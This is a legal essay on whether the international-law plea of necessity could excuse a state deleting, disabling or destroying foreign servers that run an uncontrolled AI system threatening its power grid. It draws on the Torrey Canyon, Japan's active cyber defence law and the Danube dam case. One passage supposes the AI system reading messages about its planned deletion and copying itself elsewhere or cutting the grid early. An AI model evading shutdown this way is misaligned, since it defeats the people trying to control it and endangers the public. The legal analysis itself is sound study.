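On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran aground on the Seven Stones reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End (*International Maritime Conventions Volume III*). It had a foreign owner, but an English company had chartered it. Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that the government's main aim from the first day was to keep as much oil as possible off the beaches (Hansard, 1967).

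Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, later told MPs in a speech also printed in Hansard that the best solution would have been to pump the oil into other vessels. But the tanker's own pumps had failed, and moving the remaining 90,000 tons would have taken weeks or months of calm weather. The work would also have been dangerous, because an explosion on board had killed the head of the salvage team on 21 March.

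The next best option was to refloat the ship on the spring tides, which would peak on 27 and 28 March. A Dutch salvage firm and the Navy's chief salvage officer thought this could work, and the owners of the ship and the cargo did not disagree, according to Hansard. Burning the oil was the last choice, because a tanker that somebody had set alight in the Persian Gulf had burned for months and lost less than half its oil, and bombs might release the oil without igniting it.

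The tanker broke in two on the evening of Easter Sunday, 26 March. Scientists took shortcuts to prepare for the bombing, and the authorities warned shipping. Aircraft began bombing the tanker almost 44 hours after it broke up and continued for two more days.

Accounts of the bombing's result differ. Jenkins told MPs that the operation had destroyed almost all the remaining oil, and the Commission calls it successful. According to the British Film Institute's note on its footage, *The Bombing of the Torrey Canyon*, the operation failed to ignite the oil sufficiently, and slicks then drifted towards France and Britain. Timing may explain part of the difference. The two big spills happened before the bombing, when the ship hit the reef and when it broke up, so the bombs could burn only the oil still on board. Sir Keith Joseph, speaking for the Opposition, thought a lucky change in the wind had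 saved the country.

The legal position was uncertain even at the time. According to the Commission, the ship lay outside British territorial waters, but Cline (1967), in *Canyon law*, left open whether the reef was within English jurisdiction. The government did not offer a legal justification. According to Hansard, when an MP asked what thought the government had given to the legal implications of bombing, Wilson referred him to a White Paper and to Wilson's own statement. Joseph accused ministers of "almost boastful indifference to the law".

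No government protested Britain's destruction of the ship, and neither did the shipowner. Britain had already discussed its possible liability with lawyers for the owners and insurers in the week of the bombing. On 31 March it notified the owners that it was claiming damages from them, and by 10 April the emergency had cost it about £2 million.

Britain did not plead necessity, but it acted much as a state making that plea would. It stressed an extreme danger and bombed the ship only after other methods had failed. The Commission relies on this conduct and on the absence of protest. Sloane finds the inference from silence arguable but weak. In practice, few governments had anything to gain by objecting, because the ship was already a wreck, the attempt to save it had failed, and the same oil was threatening French beaches.

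Unlike the nineteenth-century cases, the bombing supports the lower threshold of an "essential interest", if it counts as practice on necessity at all. Oil on Cornish beaches was a serious harm but did not threaten the existence of the United Kingdom, and nobody complained about the bombing.

A should not expect the same tolerance. During the debate Elystan Morgan, an MP, said that bombing a wreck was quite different from bombing a ship. H's data centre is more like the ship, because it is still working and holds hospital records and another country's payment system. It also stands on H's territory. Britain had to consider Liberia's rights over a vessel flying its flag, but it did not attack anything on another state's soil.

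### The 1969 Convention on oil pollution

Britain pressed for new rules almost immediately. At its request, officials from 16 nations met at the UN's maritime organisation in London in May 1967 to discuss whether the disaster called for changes in the law of the sea (Reuters 1967). Britain also promised working papers for the organisation's legal sub-committee (Hansard). In 1969 states adopted a convention on when and how a coastal state may intervene on the high seas after an accident that threatens it with oil pollution.

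The Convention governs how a state may act against a foreign ship that threatens it with oil pollution. According to Schaller's summary, the state must carefully assess whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, paying particular attention to the damage they might cause. It must consult the other states and private parties affected before acting, except in cases of extreme urgency, and must notify them and the relevant international bodies of its measures. The treaty also covers compensation and the settlement of disputes.

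Britain had taken some of these steps in 1967 without any treaty, when it talked to the owners, compared three methods and warned shipping. The Convention made such steps duties that other parties could enforce. It also gave states that comply with it permission in advance, so towards the other parties there is no breach for a plea of necessity to excuse.

That is why Sloane thinks the treaty weakens the *Torrey Canyon* as a precedent. If states had been content to let each coastal government judge its own emergency, they would have had less reason to agree on a treaty so quickly. The Convention covers oil on the high seas, so it does not apply to A, but it is evidence that states can agree on emergency rules in less than three years after a disaster has frightened them.

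### A similar procedure for cyber emergencies, and the 72 hours

Schaller's procedure for cyber emergencies would start from the Convention's duties. It would place duties on the state that pleads necessity, whereas most discussion of due diligence in this field is about the state whose networks an attacker uses. The state pleading necessity would have to consult the affected states, exchange information with them and cooperate in practice, through contact points set up beforehand. The procedure would also include a way to settle disputes.

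Schaller would begin with a code of conduct, because a binding treaty would take a long time to negotiate. The code could become customary law if states followed it and came to feel bound by it. Possible forums include NATO, the European Union and FIRST, a global association of teams that respond to computer security incidents. In 2015, a UN expert group had already recommended voluntary norms to reduce the risk of escalation.

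Most of this procedure would fit into A's 72 hours. With a contact list ready, A could reach H, T, P and the data-centre company on the first day and send H its evidence and the addresses of the 40 servers. H's engineers could check whether the system was there. The company might be able to suspend the servers under its contract with the customer, without waiting for a court. T could explain how long its payment system can stay offline, which A needs to know before it considers option 2. Any of these responses might make the operation unnecessary or narrower. Compensation and dispute settlement could wait until after the 72 hours.

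The *Torrey Canyon* case also suggests how A could use its time. Joseph complained that the government spent the first calm days relying on the salvage attempt, without preparing to burn the oil in case the salvage failed. Jenkins defended the order in which the government had acted, but Britain had eight days before the ship broke up, and A has three in total. A cannot wait for each alternative to fail before it starts on the next. It would have to prepare the deletion while consulting H, and decide in advance when it would stop waiting for H's answer.

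An exception for extreme urgency should not let A skip consultation, because three days is plenty of time for a telephone call. If new evidence suggested that the grid would fail within three hours, the exception would be reasonable, and A could notify H during the deletion.

Secrecy is a harder problem, which the oil treaty did not have to address because oil does not react to a warning. An AI system with access to A's grid may also be able to read messages about the plan to delete it, and could respond by copying itself elsewhere or shutting down the grid early. A might therefore want to tell only a few officials in H, over a channel that the system cannot reach, and tell the data-centre company last. But the company is more likely than anyone else to know how to stop the 40 instances without disturbing the hospital records. A may also be reluctant to reveal how it obtained its evidence,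 and H could use the warning to close the route through which A meant to act. A cyber code would have to limit how much an acting state may withhold, and for how long.

Schaller expects states to see the advantage of such rules because any of them could need to act in an emergency, and any could have its own networks disrupted by another state's emergency action. This argument is persuasive for states with similar capabilities. But a country that hosts many data centres and cannot mount remote operations would mostly be in H's position, and would have good reason to insist on strict duties to consult and to pay before signing anything.

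## Remote operations, the use of force and obligations that necessity cannot excuse

An agreed emergency procedure would not help State A if the law ruled out the plea of necessity for the act A is considering. Article 26, on peremptory norms, and Article 25(2)(a), on obligations that themselves exclude the plea, can both rule it out, however urgent the danger. A's lawyers should check both provisions before they spend any of the 72 hours on the other conditions.

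### What no emergency can excuse

Under Article 26, none of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness excuses the breach of a peremptory norm. For example, a state could not plead necessity for genocide even if it sincerely believed genocide was its only way to survive, and a court would not weigh the competing interests. The Commission's commentary lists the bans on genocide, aggression, slavery and torture among the norms that are clearly peremptory.

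Article 25(2)(a) bars the plea where the obligation itself excludes necessity, even if that obligation is not peremptory. Some treaties exclude necessity expressly, and in others the exclusion follows from the treaty's purpose. The laws of war are the usual example. States wrote them to settle in advance what an army may do in an emergency, so a general plea of necessity would defeat their purpose. If A and H were at war, A could not excuse an attack on one of H's hospitals by citing the danger to its own grid.

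A and H are at peace, so this example does not affect A. A would most obviously breach its duty to respect H's sovereignty, and that duty does not exclude the plea of necessity. Britain and the United States accepted this in their letters about the *Caroline*. A would still have to check its treaties with H, T and P for clauses that exclude or limit the plea, but the ban on force is a bigger obstacle.

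### Can necessity excuse force?

Schaller thinks it cannot, for reasons that come down to three premises:

1. Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.
2. The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is a peremptory norm.
3. Exceptions to the ban can come only from other primary rules, such as the right of self-defence or the Security Council's power to authorise force.

On this view, necessity cannot add another exception because it is a secondary rule. Schaller states this as an opinion, without arguing it at length, and cites the international lawyer Olivier Corten, who also holds that necessity cannot justify military force that violates the Charter.

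The dispute is about the second premise, that the whole ban on force is peremptory. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) reject it in *The Plea of Necessity* because a peremptory norm by definition has no exceptions, while a state may lawfully use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the territorial state's consent. In their view, only the ban on aggression is peremptory, and not every use of force is aggression. The Commission's list of peremptory norms slightly supports their view, since it names aggression and not force in general.

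A defender of Schaller's view could answer their argument by writing the exceptions into the norm. On this reading, the norm prohibits only force used outside self-defence and without the Security Council's authority, and that prohibition has no exceptions. Consent is harder to fit in, although force that a government has invited is arguably not force against its state.

The third premise could also be true even if the second were false, so the point about peremptory norms does not refute it. The Charter might contain a complete list of exceptions to the ban on force even if the ban were not peremptory. The obligation itself would then exclude necessity, and A's plea would fail under Article 25(2)(a) instead of Article 26.

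The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts were also divided over whether necessity can justify force. According to Arimatsu and the Manual's general editor, Schmitt, some held that only self-defence or the Security Council can justify it, even against a cyber operation that gravely endangers an essential interest, because force is so grave that it needs a specific exception. They also thought that force against a state harms one of its essential interests by definition, so a forcible operation would fail Article 25's test.

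The other experts would allow force on grounds of necessity in limited circumstances, because a state that could not rely on self-defence or countermeasures might otherwise have no remedy.

Neither side's reasoning is fully convincing. The claim that force always harms an essential interest seems too broad. Smashing 40 rented servers in an otherwise empty building would probably be force, but it is hard to name an essential interest of H that it would seriously impair, unless any violation of territory counts. The law does leave a gap, and A's situation falls within it because there is no culprit and no attack yet. But that gap supports using force only if nothing milder would work, and A may be able to delete the 40 instances.

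A would be prudent to assume that the plea does not cover force. Even if Arimatsu and Schmitt are right, the plea might still fail for a missile strike on the data centre, because the strike could count as aggression. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, although it allows the Security Council to decline to find aggression when the consequences are not grave enough.

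### When a remote operation becomes force

No treaty lists the cyber operations that count as force. Several states decide by comparing an operation's scale and effects with those of physical force, according to *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi 2025), a commentary for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. By that standard, code that kills people or breaks machinery is generally force. The Stuxnet malware, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, may well qualify. Yamaguchi knows of hardly any other cyberattack that directly caused physical damage.

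The threshold for a use of force is much less clear when an operation causes no physical damage. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that an operation can count as force without destruction or injury, for instance if it permanently stops the targeted system from working. Some states suggest that a severe loss of function in critical infrastructure might be enough, and Yamaguchi gives the example of a cyber operation that cuts off a power station's supply for a long time.

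How H could respond also depends on this line. The International Court of Justice treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, but the United States treats every use of force as one. If H shared the American view, it could claim a right to respond with force to a forcible operation by A.

Option 1, deleting the 40 instances, is well below the line because the servers would work as before. H could object that deletion permanently ends a program's functioning, which is literally true, but the system that Arimatsu and Schmitt have in mind is more naturally the server than the unwanted program on it. But if the tool A's engineers used also corrupted the firmware, the basic software that a machine needs to start, the servers would be useless and the result would be close to option 3.

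In one of two American operations that Yamaguchi describes, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, hacked Islamic State accounts to block the group's propaganda. The group's files sat on the same servers as civilians' data, so to get approval, the planners had to show that they could affect only the group's files. A would likewise have to show that it could spare the hospital records in H.

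In the other operation, the FBI removed malware from old home and office routers that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China, was using to disguise its traffic. The FBI first tested its commands on the affected makes of router to make sure they would not affect other files. It also stopped the routers from contacting the hackers again, with a block that a restart would undo. Unlike A, the FBI acted only on infected routers inside its own country, so it needed no excuse towards another state.

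Option 2 is the doubtful case. Shutting down a data centre for two days breaks nothing and ends by itself, which suggests that it is not force. But hospital records and a payment system are the kind of infrastructure protected under the broader view. If patients died because doctors could not see their records, H would have a serious argument that the effects matched those of a physical attack. A would have to act without knowing whether the operation would count as force, because that would depend on what happened in H's hospitals.

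Option 3 is force on almost any view if the damage is more than trivial, whether A causes it with a missile or with a command that burns out the processors. The plea is therefore open for option 1, doubtful for option 2 and probably barred for option 3, before any other condition of Article 25 is considered.

### What governments have said

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects the positions of the seven governments on Lahmann's list and the Czech Republic, which published its position in 2024. All eight accept that a state can plead necessity in response to a cyber threat. Three say little more. Japan's 2021 position is a single sentence that refers to the requirements of Article 25. Switzerland and Sweden state the general rule and add that it also applies to cyber operations.

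The German and Dutch positions are the most useful to A. Germany accepts "active counter-operations" in some situations where a state could not rely on self-defence or countermeasures. In its view, a state may act before it has established where a threat comes from, although it should always try to find out. The Netherlands cites using offensive cyber capabilities against another state as an example of what necessity might justify, and it does not require the state to determine the exact origin of the damage. The Dutch text is the only one of the eight that states the limit in Article 25(2)(a), that international law must permit the plea for the specific obligation. The Czech government says the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril, which is a fair standard for a state with three days to decide.

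France sets the clearest limit on means. It does not rule out pleading distress or necessity against a cyberattack that is less than an armed attack but creates a serious and imminent danger. The measures must "remain peaceful" and must not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned. France does not define "peaceful", but the natural reading excludes force. Option 1 would meet these conditions and option 3 would not. Whether option 2 would meet them presumably depends on what it did to H's hospitals.

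In Norway's example of a hostile operation that runs through a third country, the injured state may "destroy or disrupt" the operation, but Norway does not mention destroying the third country's infrastructure. The example therefore fits option 1 much better than the other two. It also assumes that the operation is internationally wrongful, and the French passage likewise refers to a cyberattack in breach of international law. An AI system that nobody controls may not breach international law, because only states and a few other legal persons have obligations under it. A could answer that Norway's general rule covers any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not", and that the wrongful operation is only an illustration.

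None of the eight governments says that necessity can justify force, and none mentions an AI system acting on its own. Their agreement does not settle whether A needs the plea for option 1, which depends partly on H's view of sovereignty. Yamaguchi describes two positions stricter than that of most NATO members. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory as a violation, however slight the effects, and China's position also counts unauthorised penetration of another state's networks as a violation. If H belonged to the African Union, it would probably regard option 1 as unlawful as soon as A logged in.

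### Japan's law on neutralising foreign servers

Japan has gone much further than its one sentence of 2021. On 16 May 2025 its parliament, the Diet, passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They cover cooperation between government and companies, the collection of communications data, and "access and neutralisation", which means entering a computer used in an attack and deleting or stopping the harmful program. Access and neutralisation is effectively option 1, and the computer may be abroad.

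According to Yamaguchi, a new article of the law on police duties gives the police the general power to act when they find or suspect a cyberattack, if leaving it alone could cause serious harm to life, body or property and the need is urgent. They can delete the malicious code themselves or order the machine's administrator to do so.

The armed forces, which Japan calls the Self-Defense Forces, have a narrower power. The prime minister may order them to protect important computers, including the control systems of critical infrastructure, against an especially organised and planned attack by someone outside Japan. Three further conditions must all hold:

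- The attack is likely to disrupt an essential service so badly that it gravely endangers the state or the public.
- The response requires special skills or information that only the armed forces have.
- The National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, has requested or agreed to the operation.

Even then the armed forces act jointly with the police and follow largely the same procedure. A separate provision lets the armed forces protect their own computers, and those of American forces in Japan if the United States asks and the defence minister approves.

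An independent oversight committee must approve any operation in advance. If there is no time, the police or armed forces may act first and then notify the committee, which reviews whether the measure was appropriate. They must also notify the administrator of the targeted machine. If the machine is abroad, they must consult the foreign minister beforehand, and the committee takes the result into account. This is the main check on whether an operation complies with international law.

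*Newtalk*, a Taiwanese news site, sums up the conditions as seriousness, urgency and the lack of any other response (Newtalk's *日本擬擴大自衛隊職權 平時也能用AI防基礎設施網攻* (2026)). These are close to the conditions in Article 25 that protect the acting state's interests. The summary does not mention harm to other states, so the foreign minister would be the natural person to raise it. Newtalk also reports a plan to let the armed forces use AI in peacetime to search the networks of power, telecoms and financial companies for intruders, with the companies' consent.

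The powers to enter and neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). The powers to collect and use communications data do not take effect until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, the police and armed forces can disable an attacking server but lack one of the law's main tools for finding it.

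The first public test of the new powers came within weeks. Hackers broke into the cloud service of GMO, a Japanese internet group, and traded currencies through its customers' accounts. After they demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers, GMO refused to pay and asked the government to act (Stan (2026), in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*). An official told the newspaper Yomiuri that the government does not invoke the powers at the request of individual companies. Kojima (2026), in *GMO、政府に「能動的サイバー防御」求める 民間企業の要請で発動できるものなのか*, thinks only the police could handle the case, since GMO's cloud does not seem to be among the systems the armed forces protect.

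No use of Japan's power to disable foreign servers appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened because, according to a personal blog on the law, the government does not announce operations (Jxck, 2026, *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*). If this is right, Japan could build up a practice of disabling foreign servers without other states seeing it. Secret operations do little to develop customary law, since other governments cannot accept or reject a legal claim they have not heard.

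### How Japan would justify an operation abroad

In the Diet, the government said that international law permits such operations "in certain situations". It described them as police measures, limited to the minimum necessary to prevent serious harm. It did not expect them to cause physical damage or loss of function in the targeted servers, or to escalate a conflict. Yamaguchi reads this as a commitment to stay below the threshold of force, and says the government has to honour it in practice, for example by testing its tools beforehand. On the day the powers took effect, however, a senior member of the administration compared them to the ability to strike enemy bases (TV Asahi).

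An operation that falls short of a use of force may still violate the target state's sovereignty. Sakai (2024), a professor of international law at Waseda University, analysed the problem in two steps in *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*, a presentation to the Japanese government's expert panel. The first step was to ask whether such an operation would be unlawful, which depends on its effects and on the stage it reaches, from looking around a server to running code on it. Sakai concluded that entering another country's server without authority and hacking back could well be unlawful, and that Japan should be ready for the target state to say so.

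Sakai then looked for a justification. Self-defence was set aside because the planned powers were for attacks that fall short of an armed attack, and consent because Japan might have to act without it. That left countermeasures and necessity. To justify a countermeasure, Japan would have to prove another state's breach and keep its response proportionate to the damage. Proportionality is awkward to assess when the operation is meant to prevent the damage, because there is nothing yet to measure.

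Necessity avoids both difficulties. Sakai listed ten situations in which a state might plead it, and the first is the shutdown of a large power distribution grid. He concluded that necessity was the easier justification to apply, despite its strict conditions and the risk of abuse, and reminded the panel that Japan might itself be the target of such operations. According to Yamaguchi, the panel's recommendations also describe necessity as easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures.

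Yamaguchi is more even-handed. A countermeasure might be available if a state had failed in due diligence or had not yet made reparation for an earlier wrong against Japan. Better intelligence on who is behind attacks would make this easier. Yamaguchi expects that the hardest part of a necessity plea for Japan would be proving that it had no other option, and recommends that officials write response plans in advance. A plan that puts milder steps first, such as blocking traffic or installing a security update, would help them show afterwards that the operation was a last resort. Yamaguchi also wants the government to publish its reasons for an operation and its legal assessment, at least when the target is a foreign state body.

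There is some tension in the panel's advice. Necessity is easier to invoke because the state invoking it has to show less about the other state, but it has to show much more about the urgency of the danger and about the alternatives. Routine use by Japan would be hard to reconcile with the commentary's warning that the plea is rarely available. Japan's law can make rare use more likely by requiring an outside body to approve each case, but it cannot change what H is entitled to under international law.

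If A had Japan's law, its police would be the more natural choice for option 1. Their power, like the plea of necessity, depends mainly on the danger. The armed forces' power requires an organised and planned attack by someone outside the country, which Yamaguchi takes to mean a foreign state or a state-backed group. A program that nobody directs fits that description poorly, even though it threatens the national grid. Three days should be enough to consult the foreign minister and get the committee's approval. Option 2 would go beyond what the government told the Diet, because it would stop the data centre's ordinary work. Option 3 would directly contradict what the government said.

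## The Danube dam case

If H sued State A before the International Court of Justice, both sides would rely on *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court's fullest application of the necessity test. Hungary and Slovakia both accepted draft Article 33, the forerunner of Article 25, as the standard. Hungary pleaded necessity and failed three of the conditions.

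### Two dams and one treaty

In September 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build dams, locks and power stations along about 200 kilometres of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted electricity, easier navigation and protection from floods, and promised to protect the river's water quality and nature. They agreed to share the costs and electricity equally. The treaty called the works a "single and indivisible" system.

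A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would divert most of the river into a canal through Czechoslovakia to feed a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. The plan was to run the station in "peak mode", holding water back in a large reservoir and releasing it twice a day when demand for electricity was highest. A second dam at Nagymaros, about 120 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the surges and generate another 158 megawatts.

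Czechoslovakia had to build the Gabčíkovo power station and locks and the upper part of the canal. Hungary had to build the dams at Dunakiliti and Nagymaros, deepen the riverbed, and dig the lower part of the canal, although that part lay in Czechoslovakia. Work began in 1978. At Hungary's request, the two states agreed in 1983 to slow it down and in February 1989 to speed it up. By spring 1989, the Dunakiliti dam was 90 per cent complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85 per cent. At Nagymaros, builders had put up some dykes and a temporary dam to keep the site dry, but had not started on the permanent dam.

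### Why Hungary stopped building

Hungary feared different harms at the two sites. Upstream, the old riverbed would normally receive only 50 cubic metres of water per second, apart from what went to the side channels. Hungary expected the groundwater to sink and deteriorate under the Szigetköz, a wetland plain on its side of the river, and the river's plants and animals to die out. Downstream, it expected the Nagymaros dam to erode the riverbed near the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. According to *Buds to Blossom Later* (Nagy, 2022), these wells draw river water through the bank, which filters it so thoroughly that it needs no treatment. Nagy was one of Hungary's lawyers in the case and openly takes its side.

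On 13 May 1989, three months after agreeing to speed the project up, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros and ordered more studies. It suspended work at Dunakiliti in July, and on 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia had offered to negotiate environmental guarantees, to limit or give up peak operation, and to allow 15 more months for Nagymaros so that Hungary could study the risks. In return, it wanted Hungary to resume preparations at Dunakiliti immediately.

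Hungary's own documents later damaged its case. In June 1989, its deputy prime minister passed on the findings of a Hungarian Academy of Sciences committee. The committee considered the risk of building to the original plan unacceptable, but said that "we do not have adequate knowledge of the consequences of environmental risks" and that nobody could be certain the harm would occur.

### How the Court applied the test

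After accepting necessity as part of customary law, the Court stressed that a state can rely on it only exceptionally and is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. It then listed five conditions from draft Article 33 and said that they "reflect customary international law". One of the five protects the other state's essential interests, and Schaller doubts that this condition has a basis in custom.

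The Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for its natural environment related to an essential interest. Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute, had doubted that an "ecological necessity" could excuse a breach at all. The Court followed the Commission in saying that essential interests go beyond the existence of the state and that what counts as one depends on the particular case.

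The Court then explained what a grave and imminent peril is. A peril is a risk of damage, so Hungary did not have to wait until the wells failed. But the peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", here 1989, and fear of a possible peril is not enough. Imminence means "immediacy" or "proximity" and "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'".

The Court added that a peril that appears only in the long term "might be held to be 'imminent'" once it is established that its realisation, however far off, "is not thereby any less certain and inevitable". If engineers can show that a dam will collapse in ten years unless somebody acts now, the peril might be imminent today, but if they can show only that it may collapse, the peril is not imminent. The Court applied "certain and inevitable" to distant perils and did not say how likely a near one has to be, except that a possibility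 is not enough.

None of Hungary's fears met this standard. The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros were mostly long-term, and they depended on rules for peak operation that the two states had not yet settled. The danger to Budapest's wells was more serious and more pressing, but it did not come entirely from the project. Dredging for building materials before 1980 had already deepened the riverbed there as far as the treaty required. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. The Academy's committee itself said that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after completion.

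Hungary also had other means of dealing with the dangers. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current carried away, or treated the river water before it reached Budapest's taps. Treatment would have cost more, but the Court said the cost was not decisive. Upstream, Hungary controlled the Dunakiliti dam and could have built works to regulate the flow into the old riverbed. Under the treaty, it could also take extra water in exchange for a smaller share of the electricity. The negotiations might also have produced a revised project.

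The Court also held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved that a state of necessity existed, because it had helped to bring the situation about "by act or omission". Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies and presumably knew their findings. It had later asked to slow the work down, then asked to speed it up, and suspended it three months after the second request. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. It found by fourteen votes to one, with Judge Herczegh against, that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works.

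### Objections to the Court's reasoning

Nagy objects that the Court never explained how it weighed the evidence. The Court said it did not need to decide which side's science was better founded, yet it found that Hungary had not proved a grave peril at the Nagymaros reservoir. The criticism is fair, but the result did not depend on that finding. Hungary's own scientists had said in 1989 that they could not predict the effects, and Hungary had other means of responding to the danger whichever side's experts were right.

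More broadly, Nagy criticizes the Court for ignoring the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By the end of the hearings, the two governments largely agreed on what the principle meant. Nagy quotes James Crawford, one of Hungary's lawyers, who found it surprising that the Court avoided applying the principle. In Nagy's view, uncertainty about a very large risk was a reason to pause construction and investigate.

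This argument is stronger for Hungary than it would be for A, though it might appeal to a government worried about AI because evidence about what an uncontrolled system will do is likely to be incomplete. Hungary wanted to stop building until it knew more, whereas A would be using its uncertainty to justify interfering with computers in another country, and H and T would suffer much of the harm if A were wrong.

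### The treaty, compensation and Czechoslovakia's response

In May 1992, Hungary declared the treaty terminated and gave necessity as one of its grounds. The Court ruled that necessity can excuse a state's failure to perform a treaty but cannot end the treaty. The treaty may be "dormant" while the necessity lasts, but the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends. The Court also rejected Hungary's other grounds, including a change of circumstances and new environmental law, and held by eleven votes to four that the treaty was still in force.

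The Court noted that Hungary had "expressly acknowledged" that a state of necessity would not free it from its duty to compensate its partner. The Court was recording Hungary's concession, not ruling on the law. Because the plea failed, the Court did not have to decide what a state owes after a successful one. The compensation it did require from both states was for unlawful acts.

Czechoslovakia owed compensation because of how it responded to Hungary. In November 1991 it began building a substitute dam upstream at Čunovo, where it controlled both banks, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal. Slovakia argued that this was lawful or, failing that, justified as a countermeasure. The Court held by ten votes to five that the diversion was unlawful. It was disproportionate as a countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common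 river. The Court also held, by nine votes to six, that building the dam had been lawful. Until the diversion, Czechoslovakia had only carried out preparatory works on its own territory, which it could still have abandoned if the two sides had agreed.

The Court told the two states to negotiate a joint system for running the existing works, and suggested that they might cancel their compensation claims against each other. In 1998 Slovakia asked for a further judgment, complaining that Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first. It withdrew the request only in 2017, and both states kept the right to return to the Court, according to the ICJ's press release *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017).

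Hungary and Slovakia were still arguing over water in August 2026, when a drought forced Hungary's Paks nuclear plant to reduce its output. Hungary asked for more water from Gabčíkovo and Slovakia refused, according to ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026). Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary* reports that Slovakia promised to keep to the agreed 400 cubic metres per second. The two governments had set the same figure, as an annual average, in a temporary 1995 agreement.

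### What carries over to the servers

A would have less trouble than Hungary in showing a peril. A national power grid is at least as clearly an essential interest as a wetland, and a blackout within 72 hours is close in time by any standard. Likelihood is harder to establish. A's evidence is that the system will "probably" shut down the grid, which is more than a possibility but less than a certainty, and the Court did not specify where between the two the threshold lies for a near peril. A's internal reports from before the operation would matter a great deal. If its engineers had written that they could not tell what the system would do, H would quote them just as Slovakia quoted the Academy.

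If A knew only that a dangerous system was running in H and might attack something in a few years, it would be in much the same position as Hungary. It would have to show that the attack was certain and inevitable, and hardly any forecast about an AI system could meet that standard.

The Court's examples of other means also weaken A's case. Most were steps Hungary could take at home, and some dealt with the project's effects without stopping it. H could therefore ask why A did not disconnect the grid's control systems from outside networks, or have staff run them by hand for a few days. If either would have protected the grid in time, the extra cost would probably not excuse A for acting in H instead.

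Under the ruling on preparatory works, A can probably write and test its deletion tool on its own machines while H's court considers the order, without breaching any obligation. A should be careful about going further, since some states regard unauthorised access to a server as a violation even if the intruder only looks around. If A also wants to deny any breach, it should say expressly that necessity is only its fallback, as Slovakia did with countermeasures. Hungary claimed that it had never suspended the treaty itself, but the Court took its plea of necessity to imply that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful.

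Other parts of the reasoning fit A's case badly. The Court held Hungary partly responsible for its own predicament, largely because it had signed a treaty about the dams after years of study. A has made no such agreement about the servers in H, so H would have to show that A contributed to its predicament in some other way. The Court could also expect Hungary to keep negotiating because the harm Hungary feared would take years to develop, whereas A has three days.

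The greatest difference is that Hungary mostly stopped work on its own territory, costing Czechoslovakia the benefit of a shared project, whereas A would reach into computers on H's territory that H had never agreed to share. If Hungary had met the other conditions, the Court might have had to say how much harm of this kind is too much. Because Hungary did not, A's lawyers would find nothing in the judgment about how to weigh a blackout in A against two days without hospital records in H.

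## Essential interests and grave and imminent peril

Hungary had an essential interest but could not prove a grave and imminent peril to it. State A would also find the peril harder to prove than the interest.

### Which interests are essential

The International Law Commission avoided defining an essential interest. Its commentary on Article 25 says that whether an interest is essential depends on all the circumstances and cannot be decided in advance. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* comes closer to a definition. It describes an essential interest as one "of fundamental and great importance to the State concerned" and adds that what qualifies can vary from state to state.

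Arimatsu and Schmitt use ports to show how essential interests vary with a country's circumstances. A country that imports most of its food, medicine or fuel by sea probably has an essential interest in keeping its main ports open, while one that brings these goods in overland may not. Even then, a vaccine shipment passing through one of its ports during a pandemic could be essential.

Arimatsu and Schmitt reject the idea that each government decides for itself which interests are essential, though the Tallinn wording might suggest it, because a state that defends its action afterwards has to show by an objective standard that the interest was essential. For the same reason, A cannot prove that its grid is an essential interest just by pointing to a law that lists it as "critical infrastructure". Many governments keep such lists, and if a listing were enough, a government could widen its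 defence by adding to the list.

States' lists of critical sectors also differ. According to Schaller, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 2014 on a common definition and on five sectors they all treat as critical: communications, energy, healthcare, transport and water. Some of the five states added others, including banking, food and information technology. Schaller expects China and Russia to classify sectors differently. The international lawyer Sarah Heathcote would therefore require some consensus among states that an interest is essential.

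A listing is still some evidence of how much importance A attached to the grid. A list that A published years before the crisis would be more convincing than one it amended the week before.

Among the government statements that CCDCOE has collected, the Dutch one is the most specific. It says that the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system "certainly" count as essential interests. Germany says that a state can identify an essential interest by pointing either to the infrastructure under attack and its relevance for the country as a whole, or to the type of harm. It regards the protection of citizens against serious physical harm as an essential interest of every state, whether or not anyone is attacking critical infrastructure. This would matter if an AI system were helping somebody to spread a pathogen, which endangers people without disabling any infrastructure. Germany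 also warns states not to assume an essential interest "prematurely".

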